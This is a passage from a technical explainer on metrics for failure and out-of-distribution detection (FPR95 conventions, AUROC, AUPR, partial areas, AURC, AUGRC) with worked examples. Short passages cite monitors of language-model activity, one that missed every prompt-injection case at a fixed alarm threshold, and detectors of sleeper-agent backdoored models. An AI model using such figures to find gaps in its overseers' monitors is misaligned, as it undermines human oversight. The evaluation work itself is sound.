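Detector 7 is the best of the three by the first measure and detector 8 is the worst, but detector 8 is the best by the second measure, 14 points ahead of detector 7. The rankings differ because detector 8 gives 5% of in-distribution inputs higher OOD scores than it gives 80% of the OOD inputs. This makes its result much worse on the first measure but has little effect on the second.

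Humblot-Renaux and colleagues designed these scores to expose weaknesses in the usual metrics, so the example shows that such reversals can happen but not that they are common. It is still a good reason to report both measures when detectors have similar AUROCs.

### The split in the literature

The two conventions have coexisted since the ODIN paper and Hendrycks and colleagues chose opposite positive classes. Their similar false positive rates for the MSP baseline on CIFAR-10 therefore measure different errors. The ODIN paper treats in-distribution images as positives, so its 34.7% is the share of OOD images that the detector missed. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD images as positives, so their 34.9%, an average over several OOD datasets, is the share of CIFAR-10 images that it wrongly flagged.

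The most prominent benchmark in the field changed its positive class between versions. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 30 methods with in-distribution images as the positives, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) made OOD images the positives. By these definitions, the FPR@95 columns in the two papers report different quantities, so a difference between them does not measure progress.

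Zhang and colleagues treat the anomalous class as positive because machine learning usually does and because Hendrycks and Gimpel did so in the paper that founded the field. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, however, list that paper among those that count in-distribution inputs as positive. Both readings have some basis, because Hendrycks and Gimpel report the area under the precision-recall curve with each class as positive.

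Some papers don't specify which class is positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out one example, the paper introducing SNGP, which is one of the two detectors in their experiment. A contradictory definition is harder to spot than a missing one. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 detection methods on medical images, adopted the metrics of both versions of OpenOOD, although the two versions conflict. It calls OOD images the positive class but defines FPR@95 at the point where 95% of in-distribution data is correctly classified.

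Taken literally, that definition gives every detector a false positive rate of 5%. If OOD images are the positives, the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution images that the detector flags as OOD, and the definition requires it to classify 95% of in-distribution images correctly. The results must therefore follow some other definition. The threshold that Gutbrod and colleagues describe suggests the ODIN measure, but their choice of positive class suggests the false alarm rate.

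Papers from 2026 still use both conventions. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, follow the ODIN convention. Their training method lowered the false positive rate from 30.5% to 16.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, meaning that it accepted fewer of them. Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, study networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as users in a social network. They define FPR95 as the share of in-distribution samples mistaken for OOD. On data from the streaming site Twitch, their method lowered it from 81.2% to 46.6%, which by that definition means fewer false alarms.

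Software is split in the same way. The pytorch-ood library labels OOD inputs 1 (positive) and in-distribution inputs 0, according to its *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*. Another Python library, detectors, labels in-distribution inputs 1 and then computes the false positive rate at a TPR of 0.95. The function in *metric utils* takes two lists of scores and treats the first as the positives, so the order of the lists determines which measure it returns.

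If a researcher reverses the labels but not the direction of the scores, an AUROC of 92% becomes 8%, which is easy to notice. Reversing both leaves the AUROC at 92% and changes only the FPR95, with no sign that anything is different. Anyone who copies a baseline result from another paper should therefore check that paper's definition of the positive class or, better, recompute the baseline from its scores.

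### TNR95, FNR95 and the two AUPRs

Some papers report the true negative rate at 95% TPR (TNR95), which is 100% minus FPR95, so higher is better. Like FPR95, it depends on which class counts as positive. In the running example, TNR95 is 55% when correct predictions are the positives and 70% when failures are.

FNR95, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use it, is the false negative rate at a 95% true negative rate. Because their positives are OOD inputs, it is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, which is exactly what the ODIN paper calls the FPR at 95% TPR. All the names fit into one table:

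| Name | Positive class | Held at 95% | Reported | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | Correct predictions | Correct predictions accepted | Failures accepted | 45% |
| FNR95 | Failures | Correct predictions accepted | Failures accepted | 45% |
| TNR95 | Correct predictions | Correct predictions accepted | Failures rejected | 55% |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection, often called FPR95 | Failures | Failures rejected | Correct predictions rejected | 30% |
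| TNR95 | Failures | Failures rejected | Correct predictions accepted | 70% |

The positive class and the rate held fixed are separate choices. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that warns when blur, noise or bad weather has degraded a camera image. They count degraded images as positive but set the alarm threshold on clean images, so that only a chosen share of clean images raises a false alarm. If that share were 5%, the proportion of degraded images missed would be an FNR95.

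The choice of positive class also affects the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Recall is another name for the TPR, and precision is the share of predicted positives that are actually positive. At the FPR95 threshold in the running example, precision is 8,930 / 9,200 = 97% when correct predictions are the positives and 330 / 800 = 41% when failures are. OOD papers call the area AUPR-In when in-distribution inputs are the positives and AUPR-Out when OOD inputs are.

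Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on how common the positives are. An uninformative score gets an AUPR about equal to the positives' share of the test set, which in the running example is 94% for correct predictions and 6% for failures. An AUPR of 90% would therefore be excellent for failures but worse than chance for correct predictions. AUPR-In and AUPR-Out can also rank detectors differently. Of the three simulated detectors with equal AUROCs, detector 8 has the highest AUPR-In, 92.7%, and the lowest AUPR-Out, 63.9%.

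### Stating the convention

Names such as "fpr95tpr", used in the documentation of an OOD library from deel-ai, remove part of the ambiguity by including both the reported rate and the fixed one. They still omit the positive class, so a reader who sees only a results table will not know that the library labels OOD inputs as 1 by default.

The safest definition of FPR95 describes what happens to both correct predictions and failures, so that even readers who assume the opposite convention can understand it. One sentence is enough in a paper on failure detection: "Correct predictions are the positive class, and FPR95 is the share of failures accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions."

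## ROC curves and what one point leaves out

FPR95 describes a detector at a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the true and false positive rates at every threshold, and the area under it, the AUROC, is the standard summary. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues briefly reviewed papers on OOD detection and found that every one reported the AUROC. A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95, or the reverse.

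### Building the curve

Take ten predictions, six of them correct, and sort them by confidence score. Lowering the threshold past one prediction at a time gives these rates:

| Score of the prediction just accepted | Outcome | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Correct | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.97 | Correct | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.93 | Failure | 2/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | Correct | 3/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.85 | Correct | 4/6 | 1/4 |
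| 0.74 | Failure | 4/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | Correct | 5/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.62 | Failure | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.55 | Correct | 6/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.41 | Failure | 6/6 | 4/4 |

The ROC curve plots the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the system rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. With six correct predictions and four failures, each correct prediction moves the curve up by a sixth, and each failure moves it right by a quarter. A perfect detector's curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top. A score unrelated to correctness gives a curve close to the diagonal. When several predictions share a score, the threshold passes all of them at once, and a straight line joins the points before and after.

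The area is the sum of four columns, one for each failure. Each column is a quarter wide, and its height is the TPR at that failure. The heights are 2/6, 4/6, 5/6 and 6/6, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 70.8%.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Six correct predictions and four failures make 24 pairs with one of each. The failure at 0.93 scores below two of the correct predictions, and the other three score below four, five and six of them. That makes 17 pairs in the right order out of 24. The two methods agree because the height of each column is the share of correct predictions that score above that failure. In general:

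AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUROC of 90% means that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen failure about nine times in ten. The share of predictions the detector classifies correctly can differ from 90%, because it depends on the threshold.

The FPR95 is the FPR at which the curve first reaches a TPR of 95%. With only six correct predictions, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all six, so the FPR95 here is 75%.

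*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a third way to compute the AUROC. This method sets the threshold at the score of each correct prediction in turn, averages the resulting FPRs and subtracts that average from one. In the example, the FPRs are 0, 0, 1/4, 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, which average 7/24, so the AUROC is 17/24. One minus the AUROC is therefore the average FPR over all TPRs from 0 to 100%, whereas FPR95 is the FPR at a single TPR, 95%.

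Since the FPR can only rise as the TPR rises, the FPR95 and the AUROC limit each other, but only loosely. An FPR95 of 45% is compatible with any AUROC from about 52% to 98%. An AUROC of 95% or lower is compatible with an FPR95 as high as 100%. A higher AUROC caps the FPR95 below that. At an AUROC of 99%, for example, the FPR95 can be at most 20%.

### Equal areas, different points

Two baseline results in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced ODIN, show how far the measures can diverge. The network is a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the score is MSP, and in-distribution images are the positives:

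| OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR-In | AUPR-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops from TinyImageNet | 83.0% | 67.8% | 85.3% | 80.8% |
| Uniform random noise | 83.2% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 73.1% |

Noise images and crops are equally hard to detect as measured by AUROC. Both results count as "good" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offer but call debatable. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of real CIFAR-100 images, the detector accepts about 2,000 more noise images than crops out of every 10,000 of each.

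The cause is the shape of the score distributions. Suppose every noise image had the same score, with 83% of real images above it and 17% below. The AUROC would be 83%. The threshold for a 95% TPR would lie below the noise score, so the detector would accept all the noise and the FPR95 would be 100%. Suppose instead that the scores of another set of OOD images were more spread out, with 66% below every real image and the other 34% distributed like the scores of real images. The AUROC would again be 83% (66% + 34% / 2), but the FPR95 would be only 32%.

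The real noise images probably resemble the first case, though less extremely. In a separate experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-100 network had an average MSP of 77% on Gaussian noise and 56% on photographs of scenes, yet the AUROC was only slightly lower for noise (88%) than for scenes (91%). We would expect this if noise images get fairly high scores but rarely the highest ones.

The two ROC curves from the ODIN experiment must also cross. At a TPR of 95%, the detector has a much higher FPR on noise than on crops, but the area under the noise curve is slightly larger, so that curve must be better at some other TPR. The areas under the precision-recall curves suggest that the detector does better on noise among the images with the highest scores, which affect AUPR-In most, and better on crops among those with the lowest scores, which affect AUPR-Out most.

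With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, AUROC and FPR95 rank the Gaussian noise and crop datasets in opposite orders. Noise looks easier to detect by AUROC, at 84.3% against 82.0% for crops. It looks harder by FPR95, where lower is better, at 99.2% against 66.6%.

Two detectors' curves can also cross on the same test data. Corbière and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. On CIFAR-10 failures, it had a higher AUROC than MSP, 92.08% against 91.53%, but a worse FPR95, 49.02% against 47.50%. Both differences are small enough that chance could explain them. The lunar-lander tests of Mittag and colleagues show a larger reversal, for a fault that changes how the craft moves only when it fires its main engine. One detector had an AUROC of 0.636 and a false alarm rate of 87.6% at 95% detection. Another had an AUROC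 of 0.489, slightly worse than guessing, but a lower false alarm rate of 76.4%, although neither detector would be usable at that setting.

If one curve is never below the other, its detector is at least as good for every use, and no choice of measure can reverse the ranking. If the curves cross, which detector is better depends on the threshold. Neither the AUROC nor the FPR95 shows whether the curves cross, so a plot is worth including.

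### Thresholds that nobody would use

The main objection to AUROC is that much of it comes from thresholds with no practical use. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Such an attack is useful only if its positive guesses are reliable, so false positives must be very rare. Carlini and colleagues point out that more than half of the area under the curve comes from FPRs above 50%, where no attacker would operate.

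"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Their average accuracy is the same, but the first is a serious breach of privacy and the second is useless. The same problem appears with a real attack that guesses a record was in the training data if the model fits it well. This attack is right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but at an FPR of 0.1% it identifies no members at all.

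For failure detection, the unrealistic thresholds are those with TPRs below 50%, which reject more than half of the classifier's correct predictions. The AUROC averages over all TPRs, so half of the average comes from these thresholds. A good detector accepts almost no failures there, which is one reason why the AUROCs of good detectors are all close to 100%.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a realistic threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity to predict events such as unsafe actions. Two monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. With thresholds fixed in advance for a false alarm rate of 5%, they detected 64% and 72% of their target cases, respectively. Another monitor, for AI agents under attack through malicious text in their inputs, had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of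 38 cases.

In the last result, the AUROC was no guide to how the alarm would perform, partly because it summarises all thresholds while the alarm uses only one. The AUROC also treated each attempt at a task separately, while the alarm rates covered sets of ten attempts, with a false alarm on any safe attempt counting against the whole set. If each of ten independent safe attempts has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Keeping that chance at 5% requires a much stricter threshold. Gao also says that 38 cases were too few by the study's own rules.

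### Partial areas, extra points and logarithmic axes

A partial area covers only the useful part of the curve. In failure detection, that might be the thresholds that accept at least 90% of correct predictions. Most definitions limit the FPR instead of the TPR, so an evaluator needs to count failures as positives to cover those thresholds. An FPR of at most 10% then means rejecting at most 10% of correct predictions. With correct predictions as positives, the same limit would cover the thresholds that reject at least 90% of failures.

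Partial areas also come on different scales. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), on detecting a language model's wrong answers, uses FPRs up to 0.2 and rescales the area so that chance is 0.5. *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection* (2026) covers the same range but divides the area by 0.2, so chance is 0.1. The usual formula for the first kind of scale, with a limit of *a* on the FPR, is:

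Rescaled area = ½ × (1 + (area − *a*²/2) / (*a* − *a*²/2))

Dividing a raw area of 0.11 by 0.2 gives 0.55, while this formula gives 0.75. Anyone reporting a partial area should give both the limit and the value expected by chance.

A partial area that limits only the FPR can still include an irrelevant region of the plot. Suppose that a detector is useful only if it rejects at most 10% of correct predictions and catches at least half of the failures. The ordinary partial area still includes the region below 50% detection, which is irrelevant here. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) shows that including this region can reverse a comparison between two curves. The two-way partial area, which *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022) also defines, excludes the region by limiting both rates.

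Reporting several operating points is simpler than reporting a partial area, and the results are easier to interpret. An operator can make sense of "the detector accepts 45% of failures when it accepts 95% of correct predictions", but not of a rescaled partial area of 0.75. Three or four points also give a fair idea of whether two curves cross.

A logarithmic axis helps when the useful rates are very low. On an ordinary axis, FPRs below 1% take up a hundredth of the width. On a logarithmic axis, each factor of ten takes up the same width, so the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as that from 10% to 100%. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the full curve this way and, for quick comparisons, giving the TPR at a fixed low FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. In privacy research, *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends both practices, and *LeakBoost*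 (2026) uses the TPR at low FPRs and a partial area under the curve as its main measures, with the full area only as a supplement.

One proposal would extend the practice to classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour in AI systems, such as deception, with misaligned behaviour as the positive class. Researchers would report each classifier's TPR at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, along with an ROC curve on logarithmic axes. The main reason is that rare events matter a great deal here, as they do in privacy, but results would also be easier to compare. Anthropic's classifiers for detecting "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, had AUROCs of about 97% to 99%, which leaves little room to show an improvement. The TPRs at the three FPRs leave much more room. They were 25.6%, 89.5% and 96.8% for Anthropic's main result, so most of the room for improvement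 was at an FPR of 0.001.

In failure detection, with failures as positives, the TPR at an FPR of 0.05 is 100% minus FPR95. The other two points correspond to accepting 99% and 99.9% of correct predictions. They suit systems that make huge numbers of predictions, of which very few can be reviewed, but they require large test sets. In the running example, the strictest point would depend on the nine or ten correct predictions with the lowest scores.

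### How common failures are

The share of failures in the test set does not affect an ROC curve, as long as the score distributions for correct predictions and for failures stay the same. The TPR depends only on correct predictions and the FPR only on failures, so copying every correct prediction ten times would not change the curve.

The share of real failures among rejected predictions matters a great deal to the person who reviews them. At the FPR95 threshold in the running example, that share is 41%. Suppose a better classifier made only 60 failures in 10,000 predictions and the detector's true and false positive rates stayed the same. The system would reject 33 failures and 497 correct predictions. Only 6% of the reviewer's cases would be real failures, because even 5% of the correct predictions is far more than the number of failures. The point on the ROC curve would be the same. Saito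 and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead in this way when one class is rare.

A precision-recall curve shows this directly. With failures as positives, recall is the share of failures that the system rejects, and precision is the share of rejected predictions that are failures. In the ten-prediction example, the system rejects the lowest scores first, and its precision as it reaches each failure is 1/1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/8. The mean of these values, called average precision, is a common way to compute the area under the curve (AUPR). Here it is 69.2%, while random scores would give about 40%. If every correct prediction appeared ten times, the AUROC would still be 70.8%, but the AUPR would fall to 34.7%.

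For this reason, AUPR values from classifiers with different error rates are not comparable. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results for MSP show the problem. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures:

| Test images | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR, failures as positives | AUPR / error rate | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.69% | 97% | 48% | 28 | 59 |
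| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 43% | 8.7 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 62% | 3.0 | 4.8 |

CIFAR-100 has the lowest AUROC for failure detection but the highest AUPR. Its AUPR is high mainly because a fifth of the predictions are failures. A training method that makes a classifier less accurate could raise the AUPR in the same way, without improving the detector.

Some papers adjust for this by dividing the AUPR by the error rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) does so for detecting when a language model uses a software tool wrongly. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar measure called lift, where values above 1 mean that the uncertainty score puts errors ahead of correct cases. The ratio shows how much better a detector is than chance, but the results still aren't comparable because the highest possible ratio also depends on the error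 rate. The maximum on CIFAR-100 is 4.8, while MSP scores 28 on handwritten digits. The datasets fall into yet another order when ranked by how much of the distance from chance to a perfect 100% the detector covers, with CIFAR-100 at 52%, handwritten digits at 47% and CIFAR-10 at 40%.

### The case for AUROC

Many researchers conclude that AUPR is the better measure whenever one class is rare. McDermott and colleagues argue that this is wrong. They found 424 papers that make the claim, of which 167 cite no source for it and another 135 cite only papers that do not make it. Their main argument is about how much each ranking mistake counts. A mistake here is a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and the ten-prediction example has three. Correcting each one on its own has these effects:

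| Pair corrected | AUROC | AUPR, failures as positives | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75% |
| 0.93 and 0.90 | 75.0% | 71.0% | 75% |
| 0.74 and 0.70 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 75% |
| 0.62 and 0.55 | 75.0% | 77.5% | 50% |

Correcting any pair raises the AUROC by the same amount. The AUPR rises most when the corrected pair has the lowest confidence scores, because the system would reject those predictions first. FPR95 changes only if the correction affects which failures pass its threshold.

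McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPR should depend on how people will use the scores, and that a class being rare is not in itself a reason to prefer either. They recommend AUROC when the application is unknown, because there is then no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake above another. They also prefer it when missing a positive case does great harm, as in cancer screening, because the system must then flag many cases and the order of the most suspicious few hardly matters. AUPR suits applications where each false alarm uses a lot of resources and the system can act only on its top candidates, as when a hospital can review just a handful of its classifier's predictions each day.

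They also object to AUPR on grounds of fairness. In a simulation with two groups, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. Repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved the overall AUPR mainly helped the first group, and in the more realistic version it worsened the ranking within the second. Choosing by AUROC helped both. On real data, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, and the effect was clearer where the rates differed more. For failure detection, this suggests that selecting a detector by AUPR could favour the kinds of image on which the classifier often fails and neglect those on which it rarely fails.

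Saito and Rehmsmeier's advice is compatible with this because it concerns what readers can learn from a plot about a particular dataset, whereas McDermott and colleagues discuss using an area to choose between models. A precision-recall plot can be the best way to show a hospital how many of its reviews would be wasted, even if AUROC is the better measure for choosing the detector.

AUROC also has practical advantages. It needs no choice of TPR, a random detector always has an expected score of 50%, and it uses every score, whereas FPR95 depends on the position of one threshold. It is also better than AUPR for comparing classifiers with different error rates, and *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* recommends it for that purpose. The earlier warning about classifiers that add easily detected failures still applies, so AUROC should also be reported with the classifier's accuracy.

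AUROC is therefore a sensible main measure for general comparisons of detectors, and FPR95 can be reported beside it to show performance at a demanding true positive rate. When the two measures rank two detectors differently, the ROC curves show where one detector overtakes the other. An evaluator with a particular use in mind should choose the detector that performs better in the part of the curve relevant to that use.

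## Risk-coverage curves and their areas

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted predictions against the share of predictions that the system accepts, so it depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the detector's ranking. An ROC curve shows neither this error rate nor the share accepted, because it calculates its rates separately for correct predictions and failures.

### Coverage and two kinds of risk

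The four counts from the beginning give three quantities at every threshold:

Coverage = (TP + FP) / all predictions

Selective risk = FP / (TP + FP)

Generalized risk = FP / all predictions

FP is the number of accepted failures, and TP + FP is the number of accepted predictions. At the FPR95 threshold in the running example, the coverage is 9,200 / 10,000 = 92%, the selective risk is 270 / 9,200 = 2.9% and the generalized risk is 270 / 10,000 = 2.7%. Generalized risk is always coverage times selective risk.

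Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced generalized risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* to evaluate methods across all thresholds. Generalized risk is the chance, before the system decides whether to accept a prediction, that the prediction will be both accepted and wrong. Selective risk is the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong, which Traub and colleagues consider useful to tell a patient.

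Selective risk and generalized risk are nearly equal at high coverage, but they separate as coverage falls. If the system accepted only 1,000 of 10,000 predictions and 270 of those were failures, the generalized risk would be 2.7% but the selective risk would be 27%. A system that rejects everything has a generalized risk of zero, so generalized risk means little without the coverage.

### Building and reading the curve

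These are the ten predictions from the ROC example, again accepted one at a time from the highest score down:

| Predictions accepted | Outcome of the last one | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Correct | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Failure | 30% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | Correct | 40% | 25.0% | 10% |
| 5 | Correct | 50% | 20.0% | 10% |
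| 6 | Failure | 60% | 33.3% | 20% |
| 7 | Correct | 70% | 28.6% | 20% |
| 8 | Failure | 80% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 9 | Correct | 90% | 33.3% | 30% |
| 10 | Failure | 100% | 40.0% | 40% |

Both curves end at the classifier's error rate, here 40%. As coverage grows, the selective risk rises at each failure and falls with each correct prediction. The rises are largest at low coverage, where the risk is averaged over few predictions. The generalized risk rises by 10 percentage points at each failure and otherwise stays level.

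The risk at a chosen coverage is the height of the curve at that coverage. A system that must handle half of all cases automatically has a selective risk of 20%. The coverage at a chosen risk limit is the largest coverage at which the curve is at or below the limit. With a limit of 30%, that is 70%. The curve is above this limit at coverages of 30% and 60%, so a stricter threshold is not always safer. Such reversals are also common at the left end of real curves, where they depend on only a few predictions.

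Coverage read off the test curve in this way is optimistic because the threshold is chosen using the test labels. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) instead chose thresholds on separate calibration images, and accepted a threshold only if a statistical upper bound on its selective risk was below the limit. With a limit of 5% and 1,000 calibration images, thresholding the entropy of the softmax values (a measure of how evenly they spread over the classes) gave a coverage of 84.8% on the CIFAR-10 test images. The error rate among the accepted images was only 2.05%, because guaranteeing a risk below 5% requires a stricter threshold.

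The guarantee also holds only as long as the data stay the same. Jaeger and colleagues set a threshold for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 to limit selective risk to 15%. The risk stayed very close to that limit on ordinary test images but exceeded it as they corrupted the images more heavily.

### AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all coverages:

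AURC = (sum of the selective risks after accepting 1, 2, ..., *N* predictions) / *N*

The fourth column of the table averages 25.1% over the ten predictions. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and a lower area is better. Papers usually multiply the area by 1,000, so this value would appear as 251.

A detector with random scores has an expected AURC equal to the classifier's error rate, since the accepted predictions are then no better than the rest. A perfect ranking does not bring the AURC to zero, because the system has to accept the failures eventually. If the four failures had the four lowest scores, the AURC would be 11.3%. For a large test set with error rate *r*, a perfect ranking gives:

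Lowest possible AURC = *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*)

In the running example, with an error rate of 6%, this is 0.18%.

Excess AURC is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking for the same classifier, or 25.1% − 11.3% = 13.8% for the ten predictions. It is meant to remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy and leave only the quality of the ranking, but some of that effect remains, as Traub and colleagues point out, citing several earlier papers. For example, a detector that assigns random scores has an excess AURC of 5.8% when the classifier's error rate is 6%, and 30.6% when the error rate is 40%, although the ranking is equally bad in both cases.

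Dividing the excess by the excess expected from a random ranking removes this fault. The result, relative AURC, is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for random rejection. The ten predictions score 0.48. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) use relative AURC for software that identifies molecules from their mass spectra. The software's first guess is right only 13% of the time, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 60%, and a random one 87%. Plain AURC would therefore mostly reflect the software's accuracy. Relative AURC is 0.35 for the best uncertainty score, 0.37 for the probability of the top candidate, and more than 0.9 for scores based on the predicted chemical features, which rank predictions barely better than chance.

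The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the same kind of average taken over the last column of the table:

AUGRC = (sum of the generalized risks after accepting 1, 2, ..., *N* predictions) / *N*

The AUGRC here is 17%. Traub and colleagues, who proposed the measure, describe it as the rate of undetected failures averaged over thresholds. It is also the chance that, of two predictions picked at random, the first is a failure and scores at least as high as the second. On a large test set, AUGRC lies between 0 and 50%, and random scores give half the error rate.

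### How much one failure adds

The two areas differ in how much they charge for a failure at each place in the ranking. A failure at rank *t*, counting from the highest score, is among the accepted predictions from that point on. When the system accepts *k* predictions, the failure adds 1/*k* to the selective risk but always 1/*N* to the generalized risk. Its total contributions are therefore:

To AURC: (1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + ... + 1/*N*) / *N*

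To AUGRC: (*N* − *t* + 1) / *N*²

(The appendix of Traub and colleagues' paper prints −1 instead of +1 in the second formula, but the sum gives +1.) In the ten-prediction example, the failure at rank 3 contributes 14.3 of the 25.1 points of AURC, more than the other three failures together. With 10,000 predictions the contributions, in thousandths, are:

| Rank of the failure | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
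|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.696 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.461 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.230 | 0.090 |
| 5,000 | 0.069 | 0.050 |
| 9,000 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

A failure ranked first adds 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC. This is because AURC uses the selective risk, which divides the number of failures among the accepted predictions by *k*, the number accepted. If the system accepts only one prediction and it is wrong, the selective risk is 100%, and that step has the same weight in the average as the step at full coverage.

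These amounts are large compared with published results. In Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, MSP has an AURC of 5.62 thousandths on 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images, of which the classifier gets about 500 wrong. One failure ranked first would contribute 1.08 thousandths, almost a fifth of the total. Traub and colleagues report an AUGRC of 4.93 thousandths for MSP in the same benchmark, and the same failure would contribute about 2% of that.

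### The case for AURC

AURC comes from research on selective classification, and Traub and colleagues trace it to a 2018 paper by Geifman and colleagues. Jaeger and colleagues argued in 2023 that it should be the main measure for all research on failure detection, because a method can look good on AUROC by adding easily detected failures. Reporting accuracy beside the AUROC exposes this, but someone then has to decide how to weigh the two. AURC combines them in one number with a fixed weighting. Every failure adds to it, even in a perfect ranking, so the mistakes a method causes raise its AURC as well as those it fails to detect.

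Their example is ConfidNet, whose original paper reported that it ranked failures better than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this with AUROC. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so there were fewer failures to detect. MSP averaged over dropout runs had a lower, and therefore better, AURC than ConfidNet, with 5.23 against 5.32 thousandths on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing, because the gap on CIFAR-10 is less than a tenth of what a single failure would add to AURC if it were ranked as the most confident prediction.

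### The case against AURC

The main objection came a year later from much the same research group, with Jaeger as a co-author. Traub and colleagues accept that a measure should count both accuracy and ranking, and that selective risk is the right quantity at one fixed threshold, but they reject averaging it over all thresholds. They require a measure to improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same, and AURC can get worse in such cases.

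They show this with three detectors that each rank 20 predictions. The first two have the same accuracy and the same AUROC, yet the second has a better AURC. The third has a lower accuracy *and* a lower AUROC than the first, and its AURC is still better. The following ranks are invented, but they reproduce the pattern:

| Detector | Ranks of the failures | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
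| A | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 80% | 75% | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| B | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 80% | 75% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| C | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 75% | 73.3% | 10.6% | 8.75% |

Detector A correctly ranks three of its four failures at the very bottom, but ranks the other at the very top. The one at the top accounts for 18.0 of the 19.5 points. A and B have the same AUGRC, and C has the worst, because AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC.

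Whether this discredits AURC depends on what counts as a better ranking. Traub and colleagues judge rankings by AUROC, and AUGRC meets their requirement because it is a function of AUROC and accuracy. But the risk-coverage curves of A and C cross. When the system accepts 11 predictions or fewer, C makes no mistakes and A makes one. From 13 predictions on, A is better, and it still has one failure fewer when all 20 are accepted. An operator who planned to automate half the cases would be right to choose C, so AURC isn't simply wrong here. However, the low-coverage end determines the result of a comparison that is supposed to cover every use, and on a real test set that end may consist of three or four images.

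Their paper includes a real case like this, a comparison of two scores on CIFAR-10. DG-Res comes from Deep Gamblers, a training method based on portfolio theory in which the network learns a separate score for abstaining. MCD-PE is the entropy of the softmax values averaged over dropout runs. DG-Res had the more accurate classifier and the higher AUROC, but MCD-PE had the better AURC. Of the 446 failures with DG-Res, the four most confident caused the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. When Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident failures of both methods, they found images that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the classifier may well have been right in those cases.

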